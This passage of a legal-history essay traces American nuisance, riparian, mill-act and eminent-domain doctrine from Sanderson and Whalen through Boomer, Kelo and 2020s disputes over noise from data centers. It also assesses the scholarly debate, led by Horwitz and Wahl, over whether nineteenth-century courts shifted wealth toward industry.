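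The pumps made this argument harder to maintain, because water does not naturally rise up a shaft. Clark said that miners could reach the deeper coal in no other way, so pumping was part of the natural use too. He added that even if he was wrong, the witnesses had not separated the pumped water from the water that drained out by gravity, and the company could not owe damages for polluting a brook that its lawful drainage had already ruined. As for piping the waste elsewhere, he asked where a sewer could end, "short of the sea", without someone making the same complaint.

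Clark concluded that Mrs. Sanderson had suffered a "mere private personal inconvenience". Scranton had plenty of clean water from other sources, and nobody claimed the brook was making people ill. He reasoned that such inconveniences had to yield to "the necessities of a great public industry".

Neither part of this reasoning is very persuasive. The examples of the forest and the wells concern an owner who deprives his neighbor of water. Woodward had also explained that judges made a special case of underground water because nobody could trace it, and that reason did not apply to Meadow Brook, whose course was easy to follow. The fear of shutting down the mines was more reasonable, but Mrs. Sanderson was asking for money. The court could have upheld her damages and refused an injunction to anyone who later asked for one, as it had in *Richards's Appeal*. A charge of one cent on each ton of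 anthracite would have raised $300,000 a year for people in her position. *Sanderson* therefore went further than the balancing test, which at least left Richards free to sue for his losses.

The two opinions differ on whether the homeowner or the company arrived first. Woodward wrote that the company opened its colliery after the house was finished in 1870, while Clark dated the first tunnel to 1867 or 1868. Clark did not base his decision on the earlier date, though a buyer who arrives after a mine has less reason to expect a clean stream.

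Pennsylvania's judges soon limited the ruling. In *Collins v. Chartiers Valley Gas Co.* (1890), they said it covered only damage that an owner could not avoid while using his land properly, so a well owner could still sue a neighboring driller who could have kept salt water out of the well.

New York refused to follow *Sanderson* at all. The Kerr Salt Company used water from Oatka Creek, in the west of the state, to dissolve salt deep underground, then pumped up the brine and boiled it. Salt got into the creek, killing fish and damaging the machinery of mills downstream, and the boiling left less water in the stream. The mill owners lost at trial, but the Court of Appeals reversed the judgment in *Strobel v. Kerr Salt Co.* (1900). Judge Vann would not change the law of property "to accommodate a great business enterprise". He accepted that riparian owners could make reasonable use of a stream,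 but thought no use was reasonable if it made the water useless to everyone below. As in many of the earlier river cases, business owners were on both sides. The older mills were much smaller than the salt company, but Vann thought this made no difference to their rights.

### Ducktown and the Kayaderosseras

By the early twentieth century, two state supreme courts had faced the balancing test in nearly pure form. In each case, a very large plant had clearly harmed poor or modest farms.

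At Ducktown, in the mountains of eastern Tennessee, two companies roasted copper ore in the open air on piles of burning wood. The smoke killed timber and crops on the small farms nearby. In *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co.* (1904), the farmers asked the Tennessee Supreme Court to stop it. The companies knew of no other way to treat the ore and had nowhere else to take it. Judge Neil agreed that the smoke was a nuisance, but he said an injunction would protect land worth less than $1,000 by destroying property worth nearly $2 million, about half the county's taxable property, and would drive thousands of working people from their homes. The court awarded the farmers damages but refused the injunction.

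Whalen's farm lay along Kayaderosseras Creek in New York, a few miles below a pulp mill that discharged waste containing sulfurous acid and lime. According to LexPlug's *Whalen v. Union Bag Paper Co*, the company had invested more than a million dollars and employed hundreds of people. The trial judge awarded Whalen $312 a year and issued an injunction giving the company a year to stop polluting the creek. An intermediate court cut the damages to $100 a year and struck out the injunction. In 1913 the Court of Appeals restored the injunction. Judge Werner wrote that if a court refused relief because the defendant had more to lose, it would take the poor man's property and give it to the rich.

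| | *Madison* (Tennessee, 1904) | *Whalen* (New York, 1913) |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Several small tracts, together worth under $1,000 | One farm of 255 acres |
| Plant | Two copper works, worth nearly $2 million | Pulp mill, over $1 million invested |
| Jobs | Thousands of people depended on the works | Hundreds employed |
| Damages | Money for the farmers' losses | $312 a year at trial, cut to $100 |
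| Injunction | Refused | Granted, with a year to comply |

Neil described an injunction at Ducktown as a confiscation of the companies' property without payment, though the farmers could describe the smoke the same way. His best argument was that no alternative existed, but a court's demands can affect whether one is developed. In 1907 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia, whose forests lay just across the state line, was entitled to an injunction against the same works. Holmes thought a state's interest in its own air did not depend on comparing the two sides' financial stakes. By then the companies had given up much of the open roasting and were building plants to turn the sulfur into acid they could sell.

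Neither decision necessarily determined whether the pollution would continue. At 6 percent interest, $100 a year forever is worth about $1,667. A company with a million-dollar mill could have offered Whalen many times that for permission to keep polluting, and he might have accepted. At Ducktown the companies would have had to buy out many farmers, any of whom could hold out for more money, so the case for damages rather than an injunction was stronger there.

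Holdouts were a real risk. In *Edwards v. Allouez Mining Co.* (1878), a Michigan man bought land that a copper company was covering with waste sand, apparently hoping to force the company to buy it from him at a high price. The Michigan Supreme Court refused him an injunction. According to LexPlug's *Edwards v. Allouez Mining Co*, Chief Justice Campbell dissented because the company was knowingly ruining another person's land, and the owner's reasons for buying it were irrelevant. He thought if judges could withhold protection from selfish owners, nobody's property would be secure. A year earlier, in *Ryerson v. Brown*, Cooley had similarly defended an owner's right to refuse to sell without giving reasons.

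Economists have since tried to explain nuisance law as a search for the most valuable use of land. *Madison* fits that account well, but *Whalen* does not, unless Werner expected the parties to make a deal, and he gave no sign of that. *Jefferson Meets Coase* (Claeys, 2008) argues that a theory of natural rights explains the basic American rules of trespass, nuisance and negligence better than economics does, and that this theory had considerable influence until about 1920. *Hay*, *Strobel* and *Whalen* support this argument, but *Losee* and *Sanderson* are hard to reconcile with a theory whose main purpose was to secure each owner's rights.

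### How often did judges balance?

Rosen tried to find every reported industrial pollution case from New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 1840 and 1906 that the standard legal digests indexed under "nuisance". The study left out flooding by mill dams and most suits against railroads, including many of the disputes about tracks in city streets. Rosen counted a decision as balancing only if the judge compared costs and benefits, however roughly, rather than just mentioning the test.

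By this standard, Rosen names at least 28 balancing decisions: 15 from Pennsylvania, 11 from New York and two from New Jersey. New York and New Jersey had many more injunction cases than Pennsylvania, so their judges balanced in a much smaller share of their cases.

In 15 of these decisions, the judge weighed the two parties' own gains and losses and came down for or against an injunction. Pennsylvania's judges refused it in seven of eight cases. Judges in New York and New Jersey favored it in five of seven, and their two refusals date from 1900 and 1905. So for most of the century, balancing usually helped the factory in Pennsylvania but not in New York or New Jersey.

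In another, overlapping group of 18 cases, 11 of them from Pennsylvania, judges considered how an injunction would harm the wider community. If a factory closed, the whole town's lost wages could count against the neighbor who sued. But Rosen found only two balancing cases, both for public nuisance, in which judges also considered how cleaner air or water would benefit the wider public. Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 200 households $30 a year, and stopping it would cost the town $3,000. The smoke does $6,000 worth of harm in total, but a judge who counts only the household that sued will compare $30 with $3,000.

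These figures don't support the idea that balancing was the main reason factories won. Judges could refuse an injunction under many other doctrines, which the legal scholar Paul Kurtz described in a 1976 article on injunctions against businesses. Rosen relies on Kurtz's work for these doctrines. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, for instance, a neighbor generally had to prove his case at law before he could ask a court of equity for an injunction. New York dropped this requirement in 1848. In other cases, judges counted a plaintiff's delay against him or doubted that the smoke had caused his losses. A Pennsylvania shopkeeper complained in 1894 that the steam laundry next door shook goods off the shelves and set off the electric gong several times a day. The judge suspected that bad times, not the laundry, had hurt the shop's sales.

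Krauss gives no counts for Ohio, but his cases show judges using the balancing test together with the arguments about care and district. One judge refused in 1877 to stop a stone-cutting machine because the same reasoning would stop almost any factory in the state. Public regulation did not provide the protection that private suits failed to secure. In 1898 a Cleveland judge said he had no doubt that the city's smoke injured people's health and property, but he struck down the city's smoke ordinance, partly because it was too vague.

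The main exception in Ohio was *McClung v. North Bend Coal & Coke Co.* (1892). Soot from coke ovens had killed more than two hundred evergreens on the old estate of President William Henry Harrison and made some of the family ill. The court granted an injunction despite the cost to the company. It suggested that coke makers either buy the land they would ruin or move to a place like Connellsville, Pennsylvania, where there was nothing left to destroy. The plaintiff belonged to the Harrison family, and Krauss found no later nuisance decision that relied on the case.

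There is no good evidence that the balancing test was ever the majority rule in the United States before 1913. No survey covers every state, and the best one shows that the test was important in Pennsylvania but uncommon in two neighboring states. Even in Pennsylvania, the state's Supreme Court granted an injunction against a lead smelter in 1880, between *Huckenstine's Appeal* and *Sanderson*. In 1904, the year Tennessee adopted the test in *Madison*, the Pennsylvania court rejected balancing in *Sullivan v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Co.*, a case in which ore dust from a Pittsburgh blast furnace had covered nearby houses. New York's highest court followed *Whalen* until *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* in 1970.

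Courts did not always apply strict rules strictly. According to Rosen, Louise Halper found that New York judges often gave polluters time to clean up or buy out the plaintiff, and sometimes awarded permanent damages instead of an injunction. The case reports also don't show what happened to people who settled, lost before a jury and gave up, or never sued. Rosen says nobody knows whether the reported cases are typical.

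People with less money and weaker legal claims were probably more likely to be missing from the case reports. Mrs. Sanderson could afford a fountain as well as three trials and repeated appeals, yet she ended with nothing. A miner's family renting a house farther down Meadow Brook would have had less money for lawyers and a weaker claim to the water, and would very likely have depended on the coal company for work.

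## What became of the doctrines, 1913–2026

The mill acts outlasted the waterwheel because power companies also needed dams. In the 1910s, Massachusetts landowners sued over a hydroelectric dam that they said had damaged their land and buildings. They argued that a plant making electricity for sale was not a "water mill", because the legislators of 1714 could not have had such a plant in mind. They also argued that the plant did not serve the neighborhood mentioned in the old preamble, because it sold none of its power in Franklin County.

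Judge Loring rejected these arguments. A water mill was any mill that ran on water power, whatever it made, and in 1795 the legislature had dropped the preamble about the neighborhood. He noted that the state's manufacturers had built up their industries on this reading of the act. The dam was therefore not a nuisance, and the landowners could only petition for compensation.

Missouri's judges had reached the opposite result. Their state's act let a builder condemn land, so they asked whether the mill was public. Another statute required public mills to grind for customers at least four days a week. Loring distinguished the decision by repeating Shaw's theory that the Massachusetts act took no property and only regulated the owners along a stream. That theory is harder to accept for a power plant than for a gristmill, because a flooded farmer could take his corn to the gristmill, but a plant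 that sold its power in another county might give its neighbors only damages.

Massachusetts still has its mill act, in chapter 253 of its General Laws, and Maine has a similar one. Both let the owner of a mill site dam a non-navigable stream and compensate the people whose land is flooded. The acts matter much less than they once did, partly because Congress began licensing hydroelectric dams in 1920. A company with a federal license can take the land it needs by eminent domain, so the law for large dams now openly treats flooding as a taking.

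### Rivers

Reasonable use remained the main common-law rule for eastern rivers. Kinyon and McClure (1940), in *Interferences with Surface Waters*, listed Massachusetts, New York, New Hampshire and Minnesota among the states that followed it, though they said the *Whalen* decision fit New York's rule poorly.

They also found that the natural flow idea had survived in the law of rainwater and melting snow. In eighteen states, with many exceptions, an owner still could not block the natural drainage from higher land or increase the flow onto lower land. Some judges justified this with the same Latin maxim that Kinsey had quoted in 1795. Pennsylvania was one of the eighteen, although its Supreme Court had let a coal company send acid water down Mrs. Sanderson's brook.

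The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted reasonable use in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. The second version, from 1979, lists nine factors for judging whether a use of water is reasonable. They include the value of the use, the harm it does, how easily either owner could adjust, the protection of existing investments, and, last, whether it would be just to make the person who caused the harm bear the loss. In the earlier example, storing water overnight earned the upper mill $3 a day and cost the lower mill $1. A court using this list could let the storage continue and make the upper owner pay the $1, an option the judges in *Platt* never considered.

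About half of the eastern states now also require permits for large withdrawals. Massachusetts adopted its system in the 1980s, for withdrawals above about 100,000 gallons a day. An agency decides in advance how much water each applicant may take, so a downstream owner does not need to wait for the stream to run low and then persuade a jury. But a riparian owner can no longer start a large new use just because he owns the bank. Massachusetts let existing users register and continue, which gave them an advantage over owners who had left their share in the river. Story's opinion in *Tyler* had protected such owners for at least twenty years.

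### *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*

*Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (Herzberg, 1967) reports that the Atlantic Cement Company spent more than $40 million on a plant at Coeymans, near Albany, before starting production in September 1962. Neighbors sued over the dust and blasting. The trial court found a nuisance and awarded damages for the harm so far, but refused an injunction, so the neighbors could only sue again as the harm continued. The court also estimated the permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs' properties at $185,000 in case the parties wanted to settle on that basis, but they did not.

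In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, decided by New York's highest court, Judge Bergan (1970) admitted that *Whalen* entitled the plant's neighbors to an injunction because their losses were substantial. He overruled that doctrine because following it literally would have immediately closed the plant, where the company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The court instead ordered an injunction that the company could lift by paying the neighbors permanent damages. Payment would create a "servitude on land", a lasting burden on the neighbors' properties that would also stop later owners from suing over the harm.

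Bergan had considered giving the company eighteen months to end the dust. He doubted this would work, since cement plants everywhere had the same problem and one company could not control how fast the industry solved it. The threat of closure would mainly have pushed the company to pay the neighbors more. He also thought pollution control was a job for government, which could study the health effects and spend public money in ways that a court deciding a private lawsuit could not.

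The plant had cost more than 240 times the neighbors' estimated loss, and the trial court had found that it already had the most modern dust controls available. Bergan therefore had better grounds than many earlier judges for treating closure as the likely alternative. In the nineteenth century, better furnaces could sometimes have solved the problem, and when a cheap fix exists, comparing the neighbors' loss with the cost of the whole plant is misleading.

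The remedy closely resembled a mill act with a lump-sum payment. The neighbors lost their veto, and with it the chance to bargain for part of the plant's value. Even New Hampshire's extra 50 percent would have raised their total to $277,500, well under 1 percent of the company's investment.

Judge Jasen, the only dissenter, called this "licensing a continuing wrong". New York courts had long let elevated railways pay permanent damages to avoid an injunction, and Bergan relied on those cases. Jasen replied that railways served the public, while the cement company was polluting for its own profit. He argued that the court was letting a private business take an interest in its neighbors' land, which the state constitution did not allow even with compensation. Head had objected to a factory dam on similar grounds in 1885.

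Jasen also argued that the company would have no reason to reduce its dust once it had paid. Suppose someone invents a filter that costs $100,000 and would prevent all $185,000 of the harm. A company that still owes the damages can save $85,000 by buying the filter, but one that has already paid saves nothing. Bergan thought the risk of such payments would encourage cement companies to do research. That is plausible for companies planning new plants, but Jasen was right about a plant that has already paid. Yearly damages would have avoided this problem but required more trips to court.

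### Pollution statutes and later suits

Both judges in *Boomer* mentioned the growing role of government. New York already had a statute calling for all available and reasonable methods of controlling air pollution. Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act at the end of 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972. Under these laws, agencies limit what plants may release and can fine those that exceed the limits. A coal company that wants to pump acid water into a stream now needs a permit, even if no downstream owner has sued.

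Pollution regulation corrects a weakness in private nuisance suits, in which a judge might count only the smoke damage to the household that sued. A regulator can count the harm to the whole town. But the neighbors usually receive no money when a factory pays a fine, and a factory can obey its permit and still harm the house next door. The federal pollution statutes left much of state nuisance law in place for such cases. They also set stricter standards for new plants than for many old ones, which favored existing businesses.

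Courts still disagree about how far an injunction should go. Neighbors of two poultry farms southeast of Dallas recorded hundreds of incidents of strong odors, according to the Texas Supreme Court. A jury found a nuisance, and the trial judge issued an injunction that effectively closed the farms. In *Huynh v. Blanchard* (2024), Justice Busby agreed that the neighbors should have an injunction but thought this one went too far. The trial judge then had to consider other remedies, such as smaller flocks and more frequent cleaning, according to The Texas Lawbook. That is a better method than comparing the harm with the value of the whole business, because the judge considers what fixing the problem would cost.

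In April 2026, a Texas appeals court revived a nuisance claim against landowners who had leased their land for a 200-megawatt battery plant, according to TCJL's *Austin Court of Appeals Reversed TC Dismissal of Nuisance Claim Against Landowners*. The court decided only that the trial judge should not have dismissed the claim, so it did not need to weigh the plant's value against the neighbors' losses.

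Neighbors have also begun suing over the noise of data centers and the power plants that supply them. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) describes a suit in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, over a low, hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft site. *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up* (Fearn, 2026) reports similar complaints near a Mississippi power plant. *It sounds like someone set up a vacuum* (Morales, 2026) reports that a company in Michigan that had already paid, or at least faced, fines for breaking a noise ordinance offered to buy nearby homes. An Ohio court had suggested the same solution to coke makers in 1892.

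### *Kelo* and the mill acts

In 1996, New London, Connecticut, lost a naval research center that employed more than 1,500 people. Two years later, the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. The drug company Pfizer then announced a $300 million research site beside the Fort Trumbull neighborhood. The city approved a plan to redevelop 90 acres there with a hotel, homes, offices and a marina, and expected the project to create more than 1,000 jobs. Most owners sold, but nine, who owned 15 properties, refused. They included Susette Kelo and Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since she was born in 1918.

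In *Kelo v. City of New London*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) ruled 5–4 for the city. Justice Stevens held that taking land for economic development was a public use because it served a public purpose, even if private companies ended up with the land. He admitted that many nineteenth-century state courts had required actual use by the public, but wrote that this test had "steadily eroded". His first example was the mill acts, followed by takings for western mines and irrigation.

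The mill acts support Stevens less than he suggests in his footnote. Putnam had relied on the public benefit of factories in 1832, but in *Head* the Supreme Court upheld New Hampshire's act on Shaw's theory that no taking had occurred, without deciding whether a factory dam was a public use. The case therefore offers little guidance on which takings the Constitution allows.

In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the early acts had served gristmills, which the public used because they had to grind for everyone at a fixed toll. He cited Horwitz's book for the later extension to factories, and listed decisions such as *Sadler*, *Tyler v. Beacher* and *Ryerson* to show that state judges had disagreed about private uses. He was right about the disagreement, and Virginia's colonial act fits his description of gristmills. But colonial legislators were less careful to require public service than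 he implied. Maryland let ironworks condemn up to 100 acres, and the Massachusetts act of 1714 applied to mills in very general terms.

Stevens also said that taking property from one person and giving it to another simply because the second would use it more productively, outside any larger plan, would raise suspicion. Justice Kennedy, who joined Stevens's opinion, added that courts should strike down takings meant to favor a particular private party. General mill acts usually worked one-to-one, with no plan for the surrounding area, so the majority was relying on laws that might have failed its own test.

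Justice O'Connor warned in another dissent that the ruling would let a state replace "any farm with a factory". She expected people with political influence, including large corporations, to benefit. She would have allowed a transfer to a private owner for economic reasons only where the existing use of the land was doing serious harm, as in a slum. A farmer's hay meadow would not have met that test. Cooley made a similar objection in *Ryerson*, that almost every lawful business benefits the public in some way.

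Stevens had invited states to set stricter limits, and some already had. In 1981, Michigan's Supreme Court let Detroit clear the Poletown neighborhood for a General Motors plant, but it overruled that decision in 2004. According to FindLaw's summary of *Kelo*, many other states restricted takings for economic development after the decision.

New York did not, and a county agency there condemned land belonging to the developer Bryan Bowers and gave it to a rival for a private parking lot. According to the Institute for Justice's *Can the government take your property just to hand it over*, most states would forbid such a transfer or at least review it closely. The institute represented Bowers, so its description is not neutral. Bowers asked the Supreme Court to require closer review of these transfers or to overrule *Kelo*. On March 24, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, according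 to SCOTUSblog's *Bowers Development, LLC v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling. Reason's *The Supreme Court Has an Opportunity To Correct Its Kelo Eminent Domain* reported that four justices had publicly called for reconsidering or overturning *Kelo*. *Kelo* remains the federal rule in 2026, and an owner's protection depends largely on the state.

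### Has the law turned toward existing owners?

In *Living Property*, Singer (2025) describes change as normal in American property law. After the Revolution, judges and legislators abolished rights they considered feudal, such as perpetual rents owed to a lord. Under new recording laws, a buyer who failed to register a deed could lose the land to a later buyer. Singer also lists the end of ancient lights, the shift in nuisance law in favor of industrial development, and the introduction of zoning and environmental rules.

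Singer uses this history to argue against recent Supreme Court decisions that treat certain traditional rights as specially protected. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), for example, the Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. Singer thinks judges should instead ask why a government imposed a rule and whether it is fair to make owners bear the cost without compensation.

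His history is convincing, but it does not show that the losers deserved no compensation. The farmer in the first example bought his meadow in 1790 and lost his right to the full stream thirty years later. If judges can answer him by saying that property law has always changed, a constitutional promise of compensation is worth little. With a fixed list of traditional rights, he would at least know what he was buying. Singer's fairness test could help him too, but he would not know whether it did until a court had applied it. Under the Supreme Court's approach, however, a court has to choose which period's law counts as traditional, and the river cases were inconsistent even in the 1790s.

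*How the Gentry Won*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that American law favored development over existing owners from the country's early years until the 1970s, more than English law did, and has since moved toward "stasis". The evidence for the earlier period includes the *Charles River Bridge* decision and the rule that let juries subtract a railroad's benefits to a farmer from his compensation. England refused to subtract those benefits, partly because large landowners dominated Parliament, and its railways cost more to build.

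The article's main evidence for the later period is stricter zoning, which lets a local government block new buildings. Private covenants, agreements that bind later buyers of a house, have also spread. By 2017 covenants governed the communities where more than 60 percent of new housing was located. They often renew automatically unless a majority of owners votes to end them, so they can preserve a neighborhood's layout almost forever. Since 1976, landowners have also been able to claim federal tax deductions for permanently giving up the right to develop their land.

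Suppose a builder could earn $400,000 from an apartment building that would cost each of 20 nearby homeowners $5,000 in lost light and quiet. Under the rule in *Parker v. Foote*, the builder could put it up without paying them for the lost light. Under strict zoning, the homeowners can persuade the city council to refuse permission, even though the builder would gain $300,000 more than they would lose. A nineteenth-century farmer with a veto could sell his consent to the mill owner, but homeowners cannot simply sell a zoning permit, although a city may demand fees or other benefits from the builder.

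Some scholars defend these limits. Christopher Serkin argues that zoning protects owners from sudden changes in their neighborhoods, and Richard Schragger and David Imbroscio value local control as a check on the market. Homeowners may reasonably care about stability, especially when their house is most of their wealth. But people who would have lived in the apartments usually have no vote in the town, so its council can easily ignore their losses.

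The dates are also a problem for the article, which credits the fast economic growth of 1870 to 1970 partly to property law that favored development. New York's highest court followed the strict injunction rule of *Campbell v. Seaman* (1876) until 1970, then abandoned it in *Boomer*, just as the turn toward stasis was supposed to begin. The article classifies awarding damages instead of injunctions as a rule that encourages development, so *Boomer* fits its account poorly. *Kelo*, 35 years later, also favored development. The account fits zoning and covenants much better than nuisance or federal takings law, and the article acknowledges that other histories are possible.

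The law's drift toward development can reverse in one area while continuing in another, as it did before the 1970s. Once railroads had reached most places and another line added less to the value of nearby land, landowners changed state constitutions and statutes, or elected new judges, to limit how much courts could subtract from compensation for the benefits a railroad brought. They had accepted the rule while they expected to gain from the next railroad. A similar change in expected gains may explain why homeowners in built-up suburbs resist new housing that farmers on the edge of town once welcomed, since the farmers could sell their fields to the builders. *How the Gentry Won* does not explain the later turn against development, so this is only a guess. That turn also left much of the older law in place. A suburban homeowner may be able to stop an apartment building through the city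 council, while a New Yorker living beside a cement plant may still have to accept damages instead of an injunction.

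## Who gained, who lost, and why the law changed

Historians of nineteenth-century property law have often failed to distinguish whether rights changed, whether wealth moved as a result, and whether anyone intended it. A court can change an owner's rights without making him poorer, if the right he loses was worth little or if the change raises the value of his land in some other way. He can also end up poorer under a rule that nobody designed to hurt him. These questions also need different kinds of evidence. Court reports can show a change in rights, but they contain almost nothing about how rich the parties were ten years later.

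### Growth by consent, or at someone's expense

Willard Hurst, who taught law at the University of Wisconsin, gave the first influential explanation in *Law and the Conditions of Freedom* (1956). According to Harry Scheiber's legal history *Private Rights and Public Power* (1997), Hurst found that courts often preferred "dynamic" uses of property, meaning active enterprise, to the claims of owners who wanted to keep things as they were. Hurst called this "the release of energy". In a later book on Wisconsin's lumber industry, he wrote that productivity was "the central test" of how the state governed its rivers. He thought the policy reflected values that most people shared. On this view, a farmer whose meadow was flooded might well have supported the rule he lost under, since he also wanted mills, roads and buyers for his crops.

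There is some evidence for this kind of consent. Fleck and Hanssen (2014), in *Courts, Legislatures, and Property Rule Changes*, studied the rule that let railroads subtract the benefits they brought from the compensation they owed. They found that the rule caused little controversy at first because people in isolated places had so much to gain from better transport. But people could want more mills in the state without agreeing to have their own land flooded, as the farmers above the Billerica dam made clear. Scheiber also notes that the business-minded middle class whose values Hurst described was not necessarily a majority, a criticism Hurst took up in 1979.

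Horwitz agreed with Hurst that judges favored growth but disagreed that society was united behind them. He made the argument in a 1973 article, *The Transformation in the Conception of Property in American Law, 1780-1860*, and expanded it in his 1977 book. In his account, courts made development cheaper by excusing developers from paying for the harm they did. This put the burden, in words Wahl quotes, on "the weakest and least active elements in the population". Legislatures could have subsidized development openly with taxes, but Horwitz argued that Americans promoted growth "primarily through the legal, not the tax, system".

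If a canal did $10,000 of damage to four farms and the state paid the farmers out of a tax on 1,000 households, each household would pay $10. If a court instead ruled that the damage was not a legal injury, each farm would lose $2,500 on average and the other households would pay nothing.

Horwitz attributed the change to an alliance between lawyers and merchants. As The New York Review of Books summarizes it, merchants had once settled disputes privately because they distrusted judges and juries. Then lawyers became more professional and came from higher social classes, which gave judges and businessmen more in common. Juries, usually made up of small property owners, lost much of their power to decide the law and set damages. After about 1850, judges began to present the law as above politics, which made the new rules harder to challenge.

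An older school, led by the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, had held nearly the reverse. Corwin thought protecting existing property against the state was the basic doctrine of American constitutional law. Scheiber instead sees claims of private right and public right competing throughout the century, with neither in full control. This account fits the contradictory decisions better than the others do, but it explains less because it does not show which claim will win a given case.

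### Did owners' rights change?

Wahl sets Horwitz four tests. He has to describe the law accurately as it stood at the start, show how people would have fared under different rules, prove that later decisions departed from the old law in the direction he claims, and show that judges acted together on purpose. She thinks he fails all of them.

Horwitz's starting point is open to doubt, as the early Connecticut water cases suggest. The legal historian Gary Schwartz raised a similar doubt about accident cases. According to Wahl, he pointed out that in the cases Horwitz used to show a shift to negligence, the courts applied negligence but never indicated that it had replaced a stricter rule. Schwartz also read every nineteenth-century tort case (a suit over a civil wrong, such as a careless accident or a nuisance) from New Hampshire and California, which Horwitz had not done. According to a note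 in Open Casebook, he rejected the claim that courts favored major industries and found that they held businesses to a higher standard of care than individuals.

Reading every case prevents a historian from picking only the convenient ones. But Schwartz studied tort decisions in only five states, even counting Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina. The five did not include Massachusetts, New York or Pennsylvania, and tort cases reveal little about mill acts or compensation for land taken by a railroad. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a later commentary, concludes that he read the cases mostly correctly but made the principle of paying only for fault look stronger than it was. This criticism gives Horwitz limited support, because if the fault principle stayed weak throughout the century, judges never completed the change he described.

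Karsten (1997), in *Heart versus Head*, found that judges held strongly to English precedent, and that they made exceptions and new rules out of concern for people whom the existing rules treated badly. *Thurston v. Hancock* fits the first finding, since Parker had English authority from the reign of Charles I for denying payment for the undermined house. Still, following precedent does not make a result neutral. Applying the old rule to a deep pit in Boston left the homeowner to bear the loss.

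The complaints about Horwitz's method are harder to answer. Wahl says he drew almost entirely on a few northeastern states, chose cases decided many years apart, and gave few clues about how he picked them. She also says he often relied on judges' side remarks instead of what the courts decided. Her best example is *Steele v. Western Inland Lock Navigation* (1807). A New York landowner had sold a canal company some land and then sued because water was damaging ten acres she had kept. A jury awarded her $50, and the court refused the company's request for a new trial. Horwitz nevertheless took the court to mean that the sale price already covered her loss. The judge did say the price should have reflected flooding that everyone could foresee, but he thought the company owed her for flooding caused by its own neglect.

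Horwitz made a similar mistake with *Beekman v. Saratoga & Schenectady Railroad* (1831). He was alarmed by a statement that the state could take private property for private use without paying. According to Wahl, the railroad's lawyer said this, not the court, and the statute in question required the railroad to pay.

Some of his examples are stronger. In *Lindsay v. Commissioners* (1796), South Carolina owners tried to stop a street across their land because nobody had compensated them. The judges split two to two, so the street went ahead. Wahl replies that the tide had covered the land twice a day, so it may have been almost worthless before the street was built. But she concedes that at least two of the judges may have departed from the English rule that owners must be paid.

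She also goes too far when she says that only a court's judgment counts, because a side remark can become the rule if enough later judges repeat it. Story's passage on reasonable use did not decide *Tyler v. Wilkinson*, yet lawyers across the country treated it as the law of rivers. A Kentucky judge later cited *Applegate* without most of Robertson's warnings.

Wahl's sample is also limited, because she took her cases from Horwitz's book. She can show that he misread several of them, but not what courts decided in the cases he left out, and she describes her work as suggestive, not systematic. She also does not discuss the clearest change, which came after the period she covers. In 1878 a court held that Mrs. Sanderson could recover damages from a mining company for mine water in her brook, and in 1886 the same court held that she could not.

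### Did wealth move?

A list of losing plaintiffs is not enough to support Horwitz's claim about wealth. If courts made the whole economy more productive, even people who lost a lawsuit might have ended up richer than under the old rules. Wahl complains that Horwitz never considers this possibility.

She cites economic historians who estimate annual growth before the Civil War at about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Some think growth quickened after 1820, and some that it slowed a little after the mid-1840s, but most reject the old idea of a sudden takeoff. Inequality seems to have changed little. Lee Soltow found that the distribution of wealth, particularly in the South, was fairly stable from 1790 to 1850, and that the proportion of poor people stayed roughly constant until 1860. He also measured inequality in house values on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything),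 and found 0.643 in 1798 and 0.39 in 1970. Those dates are too far apart to show what courts did in between.

These estimates are evidence against the view that judges set off a boom or caused a large, general rise in inequality, but they can't rule out that judges redistributed wealth. Suppose a farmer has $3,000 and a mill builder has $1,000, and after twenty years of new rules the amounts are reversed. Every measure of inequality would be unchanged. Stable regional figures could hide thousands of such transfers.

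Growth rates are a worse problem, because small differences in them can reverse the answer. Take a farm family that earned $300 in 1800, in an economy where incomes grow by 1 percent a year under the new rules. By 1860 the family would earn about $545, but the new rules cost it 5 percent of that, leaving $518. Under the old rules, it would have earned $484 if incomes had grown by 0.8 percent a year, making the change a gain, but $529 if they had grown by 0.95 percent, making it a loss. Nobody can estimate what growth would have been under different property law to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Wahl acknowledges that without such an estimate her figures cannot settle the argument against Horwitz.

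A rule can also raise total wealth while making some people poorer. Economists usually call a change efficient if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. Under this test, known as Kaldor-Hicks, storing water is efficient if it earns one mill owner $3 a day and costs the mill below him $1. The stricter Pareto test approves a change only if somebody gains and nobody loses, so the upper owner would have to pay the lower one that $1. Wahl accepts that a change in the law can pass the first test and fail the second, so her argument that judges chose efficient rules is compatible with much of what Horwitz said about the losers.

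She suggests that nobody really loses when courts replace a veto with accurate damages, but that is true only if the owner would not have received more than those damages for his consent. The farmer who could have charged the mill $274 a year for his meadow loses a good deal when a jury awards him $48, even if the hay was worth exactly $48.

Novick (1977), in *Review of “The Transformation of American Law, 1780—1860,” by Morton J. Horwitz*, overlooks this as well. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely, they will put land to its most valuable use whichever side the law favors. Novick therefore finds it hard to see why changing liability rules should redistribute anything. But Coase's argument concerns how people use the land, not who pays whom. The pond may cover the meadow under either rule, but the farmer's income depends on which rule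 applies. Horwitz made essentially this reply in a footnote.

Novick's stronger objection is that Horwitz never estimates how much money the new rules saved businesses, and the savings may have been small beside their other costs. Railroads could often avoid paying for haystacks that their sparks set on fire, but courts held them to a high standard of care toward passengers, which probably cost them more. Novick argues that judges who wanted to make the poor pay for railroads would have excused the companies from paying for injuries to working-class passengers before excusing them from paying for fires on landowners' farms. Railroads were also modest businesses when much of the law changed. Even in the 1850s, investment in them came to only about 2 percent of national output.

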